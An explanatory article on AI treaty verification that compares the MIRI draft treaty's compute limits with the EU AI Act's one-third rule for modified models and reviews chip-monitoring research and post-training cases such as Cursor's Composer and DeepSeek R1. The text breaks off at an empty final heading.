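# Can treaty inspectors tell fine-tuning of existing models from new frontier development?

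## How a draft treaty and EU law separate fine-tuning from new models

A large language model is a file of numbers, called model weights, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further. The first stage of training is pre-training, in which the developer starts with random weights and adjusts them until the model predicts a very large dataset well. All later training is post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, usually to fit the model to a task, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, without changing the weights.

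Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access, while others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that downloads one can skip pre-training and spend its whole budget on post-training.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic steps it takes. They write these counts as powers of ten, so 10^24 FLOP is ten times as much as 10^23. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a government requires a report or a licence, or forbids the run. A treaty built on such thresholds would stop or license the largest runs but allow smaller changes to existing models, so it needs a rule for telling the two apart.

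No treaty of this kind is in force. The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, are still at the stage of talks. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September the talks turned to a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, and Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, listed mistrust among the obstacles. Days later both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents, with the next exchange due in November (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither arrangement, as announced, involves limits on training or inspectors in data centres. A draft treaty that no government has adopted and a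 European law with a different purpose do draw a line between new models and modified ones.

### Three limits in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out the full text, article by article, for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Scher and colleagues warn that the numbers in the draft are their best guesses and "should still be treated only as guesses".

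The draft treaty sets three compute thresholds. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP but below these bans are legal only under supervision. The developer must report the run in advance, show the technical body its training code and data, and wait for written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and must hand over checkpoints of the model on request. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval.

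The threshold for the overall ban is slightly below the training compute of the leading open-weight models of mid-2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, used 3 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. They chose a lower figure to leave a buffer, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute each year. The bottom limit, 10^22 FLOP, is meant to protect hobbyists, and nobody would cross it by accident. Reaching it takes roughly a week on sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

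The middle limit exists for a different reason. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of those models have public weights. No inspector can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, so Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using these models. They think a treaty can still prevent large modifications of them.

If the draft had only its overall ban, a laboratory could download DeepSeek-V3 and add 9 × 10^23 FLOP of its own training. The new run would be under the limit, but the finished model's total training compute would be 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost four times what a new model could legally have. The draft's lower ceiling on post-training cuts the permitted addition to about 10^23 FLOP.

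The draft's definition of post-training matters more than the number. Article II counts two kinds of training as post-training. The first is the usual kind, a training run that takes place after a model's pre-training. The second is "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force", whatever the technique. A developer might take such a model and train it on trillions of words of fresh web text, with the same code and objective as in pre-training. Engineers would call this continued pre-training, but the draft classifies it as post-training because the original model predates the agreement.

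Under these rules, a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP that starts from random weights falls below the overall ban and can go ahead with the inspectors' approval, but a run of the same size breaks the post-training ban if it starts from the weights of a model that predates the treaty. The chips, data and software may be identical in both cases, so an inspector has to know which weights the run started from to apply the rule.

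This shifts the burden of proof, but I don't think it is a flaw, because old weights are the product of years of training at a banned scale.

Negotiators would have to settle whether the draft's 10^23 FLOP ceiling on post-training also applies to new models. Under the wording of Article II it does, since post-training includes any run that follows pre-training. The notes to Article IV, however, describe the ceiling as meant for models older than the agreement. A developer who pre-trains a new model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and then spends 1.5 × 10^23 on reinforcement learning would stay under 10^24 in total, but would break the 10^23 ceiling if it covers new models.

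The draft also leaves unclear how to count a series of runs. Articles II and IV set limits per training run and give no rule for adding up successive runs on the same weights, so five runs of 10^23 FLOP each would do the same training as one run of 5 × 10^23. The approval procedure offers some protection, because inspectors would see each of the five applications and could refuse the second. It offers less protection against small clusters, since the draft lets owners keep the computing capacity of up to sixteen H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster takes 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, which they consider somewhat impractical for a violator. At the same speed, it reaches the post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, which is practical.

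They argue for restricting research as well as training, partly because a new method could make much better use of fine-tuning. On the historical trend they cite, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Such a method could reduce it faster than that, with little warning.

### What other proposals do about post-training

Most treaty proposals set no numerical threshold for post-training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four focus on verification methods and leave the thresholds open. The other four, all from 2025, are the MIRI draft, a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

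| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Rule for post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Ban above 10^23 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence for modifications that increase capability |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | None listed |

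The thresholds for the bans differ by a factor of a thousand, which shows how little agreement there is on where danger begins. If a plan has no post-training rule, how much fine-tuning it allows depends largely on whether its general limit counts the compute already used to train the base model. If the limit counts only the new run, a ban at 10^25 would let a developer further train gpt-oss-120B with almost twice the compute used to train it originally.

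Miotti and colleagues instead make a gain in capability the trigger for needing a licence. This directly targets what people worry about, and it would catch a modification that uses little compute but has large effects. But a licence has to come before the run, so someone must forecast what the run will do to the model. Scher and colleagues say they too would prefer limits on capability, but settled for limits on FLOP because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained.

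### The EU's one-third rule

The European Union needed to distinguish fine-tuning from new models in order to assign responsibility. Its AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the firm that develops the model and places it on the EU market. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk, and the provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

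A recital of the Act acknowledges that people may fine-tune a model into a new one but does not say at what point this happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give an answer that depends first on who does the training.

A model's life begins at the start of its large pre-training run, and all later development by the original developer, or on its behalf, counts as the same model, however extensive it is. For anyone else, the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses compute as an indicator of such a change. An outside modifier becomes a provider when the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. When fine-tuning happens through a developer's own online service, it may be unclear who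 is modifying the model, and the Commission suggests in its guidelines looking at who controls the weights.

The Commission made the limit proportional to treat models of different sizes alike. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of data, so fine-tuning on the same dataset takes more FLOP for a large model than for a small one. A modest adjustment to a large model would therefore exceed a fixed limit.

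Fractions need a denominator, though, and many developers do not disclose their training compute. If an outside modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, fixed limits replace the fraction:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original is a model with systemic risk (a third of 10^25);
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models (a third of 10^23, the level at which the Commission generally considers a model general-purpose).

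In an earlier version, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), which opened that April, even a developer's own later training could produce a distinct model if it exceeded a fixed compute limit. The limit was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the general duties and about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the duties on systemic risk. The final guidelines dropped this test for original developers. They apply the compute threshold only to downstream actors, as the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out.

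In the Commission's terms, a laboratory could follow its pre-training run with ten times as much reinforcement learning and still have the same model. That is harmless in EU law, perhaps even strict, because the provider's duties last for the model's whole life, however much it is trained. The same definition would be a serious problem in a treaty that banned new models but permitted changes to old ones, because it would allow the extra training and give the widest exemption to the developers with the most chips.

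A modifier who crosses the one-third threshold may legally continue but takes on a provider's duties. For an ordinary model, those duties cover only the modification, including what changed and what data went into it. If the original model carries systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold in 2025 and described the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

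The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have revised the one-third figure. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission can therefore restrict a model's access to the European market because its provider failed to meet its duties, but not because of how much training the provider did.

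### One training run under both texts

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model that is older than the treaty and took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about the size of gpt-oss-120B, and trains it further with 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Under the EU guidelines, the company does not become a provider, because the new training used a tenth of the original training compute and the threshold is a third, or about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Old and new training together come to 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the model also stays below the 10^25 FLOP threshold for the presumption of systemic risk.

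The MIRI draft caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP, regardless of the size of the original model. The run is five times that limit, so the draft prohibits it.

Measurement error would not change either result. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute within 30%, and an error of that size would not raise a tenth to a third or reduce five times the ceiling to the ceiling itself. Counting rules could matter more in other cases. For models without systemic risk, the Commission's guidelines count compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the Commission uses a wider count that includes compute for generating private synthetic data, even samples the developer discards. Reinforcement learning uses compute both to generate attempts and to learn from them, so the amount measured may depend on which count applies.

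The EU result also depends on the company knowing, or being able to estimate, the 5 × 10^24 figure. If it cannot, and the base model has no systemic-risk classification, the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10^22 applies. The same run would then be fifteen times over the limit, and the company would become a provider. If OpenAI had done the training on its own model, no amount of compute would have produced a new model under the guidelines, but the draft treaty would still have banned the run.

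The MIRI draft treaty's ceiling is lower than the EU line only for models that took more than 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. At that size, a third of the original compute, which is the EU line, equals the treaty's ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. The gap widens as base models grow. The ceiling is 2% of the original training compute for a model of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and 0.1% for one of 10^26. For models below 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the EU line is lower. A company that adds 9 × 10^22 FLOP to an old model of 10^23 nearly doubles its training compute and becomes a provider in the EU, but under the draft treaty it could do this legally, with the inspectors' approval.

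## What monitoring of chips can show about training

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. A treaty could therefore control the chips instead of the models. The same chips are used to train new models and to fine-tune existing ones, so inspectors who knew where the chips were and what each was doing might detect any training run above the treaty's limit without having to determine which kind it was.

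### The case for watching chips

Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but a chip is a physical object with a manufacturer and a serial number. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record every new chip.

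Chips already sold are harder to follow, but most have a known owner. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Large sites are also visible from above. A data centre with the computing capacity of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building its size. One image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all the smaller ones.

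Once inspectors have located the chips, they can work out how the chips' time was used. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a registry in which a data centre lists what its chips have done. Inspectors check the entries, for instance by re-running part of the declared work. If the hours left unexplained are too few for a banned run, no banned run took place there. At the speed the MIRI draft treaty assumes, 10^24 FLOP takes about 281,000 H100-hours. This figure is the same whether the chips are used for pre-training, fine-tuning or a technique not yet invented.

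If inspectors cannot establish what a set of chips is doing, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. Inspectors therefore never have to prove that a suspicious workload is illegal, because the operator must satisfy them that it is allowed or lose the use of the chips.

### What sixteen chips can do

Accounts of this kind cover only the chips that inspectors know about, and the draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. To estimate how fast such a cluster could train a model, Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers and reach half their peak speed, assumptions they call realistic but optimistic. Under these assumptions, each H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second.

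At that rate, and if speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, clusters of different sizes would reach the draft's thresholds for supervision (10^22 FLOP), post-training (10^23) and all training (10^24) in these times:

| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
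| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

The post-training limit is the harder one to enforce. Few people would run a cluster for two years to produce a model that would have been near the frontier when they started, but 73 days is an ordinary length for a project. Lowering the size of unmonitored clusters to eight chips, which Scher and colleagues mention as a possible revision, would only lengthen that to about five months.

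Hidden clusters raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find a site with 10,000 chips easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to be quite difficult below 100. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would exceed the post-training limit in little more than a day. To enforce that limit as reliably as the overall ban, inspectors would have to find sites a tenth as large.

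### Telling training from inference

Inspectors know where the chips are in a declared data centre, but they have to find out what the chips are doing, because running existing models stays legal. Inspectors can enforce a limit if they can tell permitted items from forbidden ones, a condition known in arms control as distinguishability.

Negotiators have sometimes kept items that look alike physically apart. A space rocket resembles an intercontinental missile, so the START I treaty of 1991 forbade the parties to keep such missiles at space-launch facilities. Negotiators have also left out activities that were too difficult to detect. The 1963 test ban, for example, excluded underground nuclear tests for this reason. Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents for their draft.

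Training and inference differ physically. During inference, data passes forward through the model to produce text. During training, the software also works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, then a program called the optimiser updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much as processing it.

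Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for this difference in the sensors built into Nvidia chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar readings once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific simulation and video rendering. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to label each 30-second stretch as training or not, and it was right 98.2% of the time.

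The classifier did impressively well with such coarse readings, but it also labelled 3% of the non-training stretches as training. At that rate, a chip running only inference would set off almost ninety false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that persist. The largest machine in the study had eight chips. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, and Rahman and Tajdari assume protective hardware that would prevent the operator from falsifying them.

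An external probe avoids that assumption. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cables of a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. The optimiser's update was the easiest part of training to recognise, apparently because the chip is waiting for memory during it and draws less power.

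Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded an operator's declared work and flagged anything unlike it, whereas both previous studies taught a classifier to recognize training. The data came from one H200 running a small model of 168 million parameters, in 62 runs totaling 23.4 hours. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. Running continuously through a test day, it caught all 188 periods of training that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

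The method needs a complete record of the permitted work. When Kimpson left the phase in which a model reads its prompt out of the record, the check flagged every window of that phase. The check also flagged undeclared work unrelated to AI, and a run that calculated weight updates and then discarded them all. An alarm based on the current therefore shows that the chip did something undeclared, but not that any model changed.

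So far, the evidence that a whole building's power draw can reveal training comes from simulation. Chips that train a model together compute, then pause to exchange results, about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. In simulated five-minute recordings, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs and gave false alarms in 1% of recordings without training. It needs only two power readings a second, so the meter can be simple.

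Disguise weakens all of these signals to some degree.

A compute threshold also requires inspectors to know how much training took place, and power readings are much worse at showing that. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that the energy used per operation varies, so the same power reading fits very different amounts of arithmetic. The paper uses measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips to calculate how much undeclared work a reading fails to rule out. In the worst case it was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, which makes the reading nearly useless as a limit. A verifier with the most access the paper considers, including the ability to re-run the declared work, could reduce the figure to 0.059.

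If the 5.9% figure also held for a site with 10,000 H100s, the unexplained share would be enough to reach 10^23 FLOP in two days. Inspectors could therefore use power readings to support their accounts, but could not enforce the post-training limit with those readings alone.

### Proofs of compartmentalization

Inspectors could also check what goes into and out of the chips. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) proposes a test based on a property that, according to the paper, inference naturally has and frontier training cannot have. Each output of a compartmentalized data centre depends only on fixed weights, a small input and a limited amount of computation. The test works roughly as follows:

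1. The operator commits to a set of model weights and the code that runs them, so that any later change would be detectable.
2. Devices record the traffic into and out of the chips, and the operator divides it into pairs, matching each output with the input that produced it.
3. Inspectors choose pairs at random. The operator must reproduce each chosen output exactly from the fixed weights and the paired input, within set limits on the size of the input and the amount of compute.
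4. If the operator cannot do so, the output depended on something else, such as weights that have changed since the first step.

The aim is to monitor chips without revealing the developer's secrets. Inspectors can compare cryptographic fingerprints of the data without reading it, and random sampling keeps the cost of inspection down. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a related design that taps the network and re-runs samples of the recorded work in isolated environments.

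Ordinary inference fits easily within the limits. Even a very long prompt of a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, takes up only about 2 megabytes. Training on a trillion tokens, a modest amount for a large model today, requires a million times as much input as that prompt and more than a million times as much compute.

If someone counts each training step as a separate request, the weights that step starts from count as input, because the previous step produced them and the operator did not fix them at the beginning. Together with the optimiser's records, they come to something like 10 to 20 terabytes for a very large model, about seven orders of magnitude more than the 2-megabyte prompt. The case for the test rests on this kind of reasoning about what training requires, and the paper extends it to training algorithms designed to pass the test.

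Large fine-tuning runs would fail as well. A run of 10^23 FLOP on DeepSeek-V3 would use about a thirtieth of the model's original training compute, and so about a thirtieth as many tokens. Even if the original training had used only a trillion tokens, the new run would need more than 30 billion, over 30,000 times as many as the million-token prompt.

This makes the test attractive for data centres that only run finished models. But permitted fine-tuning would also fail the test. The START I treaty's solution would carry over fairly well. Operators would do permitted fine-tuning in separate facilities, so any training in an inference facility would be a violation.

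### Why reinforcement learning looks like inference

Reinforcement learning makes even training and inference hard to tell apart. During a run, the model attempts tasks, often by writing long pieces of reasoning or code. Physically, generating these attempts is inference, and it uses much of the compute. Even a perfectly working probe on the power cable could therefore show inference for much of a training run. None of the studies of telemetry, current and power lists a reinforcement learning run among its data.

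Limits on communication between chips have a similar weakness. Scher and Thiergart considered such limits especially promising, because chips that train together must exchange gradients, the adjustments calculated at each step. A large model's gradients are enormous, while inference only needs to send text. But *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that a large fraction of reinforcement learning is inference and needs little communication, so the limits might not slow it much.

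Compartmentalization solves only part of this. The attempts would pass the test because the operator can reproduce each one from fixed weights, but the weight updates would fail it if they happen on chips the inspectors watch. Inspectors cannot tell from the chips that generate the text whether it goes to customers or back into training.

The draft treaty includes reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run, but its definitions do not specify whether the compute used to generate the model's attempts at tasks counts towards the limit. Counting it would require inspectors to separate text generated for customers from text generated for training, while excluding it would leave much of the run outside the limit.

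### Fine-tuning and pre-training

None of these studies tests whether a monitor can tell fine-tuning from pre-training. Gargiulo and Kulp made all their training recordings using existing open-weight models. They recorded full fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (which trains only a small set of added weights) and gradient accumulation (which processes several batches of data before each update), and labelled them all "training". Rahman and Tajdari also group fine-tuning with all other training. The results of both studies are good evidence that a monitor can tell fine-tuning from inference, which is useful to a treaty that limits fine-tuning.

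The closest evidence comes from the simulation of data-centre power, in which power use cycles 0.3 to 0.7 times a second during fine-tuning and 0.5 to 1.5 times a second during other training, so the two ranges overlap. The rate also depends on the size of the model, the amount of data per step and the hardware, none of which shows where the weights came from. But Kimpson and colleagues used their detector to distinguish a large training run from inference, not fine-tuning from other training. When they simulated a data centre with several jobs, they included small fine-tuning runs in the background of both the training and inference cases.

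A better sensor is unlikely to let inspectors tell fine-tuning from pre-training, because a step of either consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and an update. The two kinds of run differ in their starting weights and, usually, in their number of steps.

Permission to fine-tune could make a monitor less useful. Kimpson's check accepts whatever resembles the recorded work. Once those recordings included enough full fine-tuning, it no longer flagged a separate fine-tuning run. A data centre approved for small fine-tuning jobs would need recordings of that kind.

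Inspectors can still work out the size of a run, or at least an upper bound on it, from the number of chips and how long they were busy. Under the draft treaty this is often enough, because a run's legality depends on its starting weights only if it uses between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors cannot tell from chip readings whether a run in that range is allowed.

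## How much capability post-training can add

A ceiling on post-training is useful only if runs below it add little capability. There is a serious argument that no practical ceiling could ensure this.

For most language models before late 2024, pre-training took about a hundred times as much compute as post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers then began using reinforcement learning to make "reasoning models", which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. After that, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods gave the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o. If they are right, a ban on new base models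 would not have stopped OpenAI from making any of them.

Post-training also takes a growing share of the compute. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that RL added about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models. In July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that RL for its Grok 4 model had used as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that RL compute is growing tenfold every four months, a pace that could not last much more than a year.

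Any company with enough chips can do this kind of training on a public model, and in 2026 one did.

### Cursor's Composer models

In March 2026 Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI agents, released a programming model called Composer 2 without disclosing that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Within a day a developer found the Kimi name in data that Cursor's servers returned, according to Synopticon Research's *Moonshot Built the Engine. Cursor Sold the Car* (2026). Moonshot confirmed that Composer 2 used its model and said that Cursor had access through a commercial partnership, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces.

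The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of training. Cursor first continued pre-training on a large dataset of mostly code, ending with a short phase of fine-tuning on programming tasks. It then ran large-scale RL in copies of its own product, using chips spread over three regions. Each update to the trillion-parameter model compressed to a few gigabytes, so a large RL run does not have to take place in one building where inspectors might look for it.

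Cursor tested the result on two public benchmarks and on CursorBench, which consists of tasks from Cursor engineers' work. Scores are percentages, with developers' published figures in brackets where they differ.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
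| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2.5 followed in May, built on the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks (Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*). In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. Composer 2.5 came within a point of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on both public benchmarks, though GPT-5.5 was 13 points ahead on Terminal-Bench. The independent firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its index of coding agents, with 63 points against 67 for Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5 (*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*).

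So Cursor roughly matched the leading developers in programming without having pre-trained the base model. But the gain was largest on the kind of work Cursor trained it for. Composer 2 beat its base model by 25 points on Cursor's own tasks and by 14 on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it led by 9 points when Cursor ran both models, but by less than one point against the score Moonshot published for the base model. Cursor says it specialised the model entirely in coding, and none of these results measures how its abilities in other fields, such as biology, changed.

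Cursor's training run is some evidence that RL enabled a model to solve problems its base could not. Both the average success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once in several attempts rose during the run. If RL only made the model more consistent at tasks it could already solve occasionally, which is a common objection, only the average should have risen.

### How much compute Cursor added

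Cursor has not published its training compute in FLOP, but it has published shares, and Moonshot has published enough to estimate the base. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, so the smaller number counts. The estimate goes as follows:

1. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion, or 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP.
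2. It then took a late checkpoint of K2 and trained it on another 15 trillion tokens of text and images, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026). That adds another 2.9 × 10^24, and a final stage on long documents adds about 0.1 × 10^24. The base therefore took about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, leaving out Moonshot's own RL.
3. For Composer 2, Cursor said that about a quarter of the total compute came from the base. Cursor's three quarters would then be about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.
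4. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* page puts the company's own share at 85%. That makes 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 3.9 × 10^25.

Zhijian Jun's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor's chart gives Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 7.5% each. Two runs of 15 trillion tokens each should produce equal shares. Synopticon Research has a lower figure for Composer 2, 1.0 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, mainly because it counts only the second of those runs as the base. For scale, Epoch AI estimates 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about the same as the total for Composer 2.5.

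Both models would have exceeded both limits. Composer 2 exceeds the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^23 FLOP about 180 times over, and Composer 2.5 about 330 times. The EU's one-third rule can be checked without a FLOP estimate, because Cursor's own shares show that the added training was three times the original for Composer 2 and almost six times for Composer 2.5.

The FLOP figures depend on what Cursor means by "compute", which it does not define. If its shares refer to chip-hours, the figures are too high, because chips do less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pre-training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pre-training reaches 15–35% of a chip's peak speed, and that RL reaches 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in an appendix. Composer 2.5 would drop below the EU line only if RL were 17 times less efficient than pre-training,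 which takes figures from the far ends of those ranges. Even a 35-fold difference, the largest the ranges allow, would leave it at nine times the treaty's ceiling.

Composer is therefore a strong argument against a treaty that limits only new models, but a poor one against a treaty that also limits post-training. At the speed the draft assumes, Cursor's share of the training for Composer 2.5 would take 39 days on 10,000 H100 chips and more than ten years at a hidden site with 100.

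### Cheaper routes

Smaller runs are the greater worry. The best-documented example is DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model released in January 2025. DeepSeek first applied RL alone to the base version of DeepSeek-V3 to produce R1-Zero, then used R1-Zero's output to help train R1. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, the company reported that the R1-Zero run took about 101,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 and the R1 run about 41,000.

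An H800 can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, so R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours would come to 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP at full speed. Denain and Wu's two ranges for RL both fall within 1–20% of full speed. At those rates, R1-Zero took between 4 × 10^21 and 7 × 10^22 FLOP, and the R1 run took between 1.5 × 10^21 and 3 × 10^22.

Both runs fit under the 10^23 ceiling, and neither used more than about 2.5% of the base model's original compute. Yet RL raised the base model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, from about 16% to over 70%. Under the draft treaty, either run would have needed inspectors' approval if it exceeded 10^22 FLOP, and they could have refused. On sixteen unmonitored chips, the R1-Zero run would take about nine months if it fit in memory, which it probably would not without slow workarounds. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes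 of memory in total. The model's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes even at 8 bits each, and training also has to store gradients and the optimiser's records, which usually need more space than the weights.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, takes even less compute. Early in 2025 a group led by Stanford researchers collected 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models, and fine-tuned the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B on them. Training took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s. Even at the chips' full speed, that is less than 3 × 10^19 FLOP, a few thousandths of the level at which the draft treaty requires approval. The resulting model, s1, solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems, where the original had solved 8. When the researchers forced it to reason for longer, it solved 17.

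The test had only thirty problems. A thousand examples cannot have taught the model much mathematics, so Qwen probably already had the knowledge and learned from the examples to reason at length. The gain therefore depends on a strong base model and a stronger teacher model, but both exist. Companies also use the method on a far larger scale. Anthropic has said that the Chinese developer MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, as Denain and Wu note.

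| Training | Compute added (FLOP) | Share of base model's compute | Under 10^23? | Under one third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | about 3.3 × 10^25 | about 570% | No | No |
| Composer 2 | about 1.8 × 10^25 | about 300% | No | No |
| R1-Zero | 4 × 10^21 to 7 × 10^22 | 0.1–2.4% | Yes | Yes |
| s1 | under 3 × 10^19 | under 0.001% | Yes | Yes |

### Whether the gains continue

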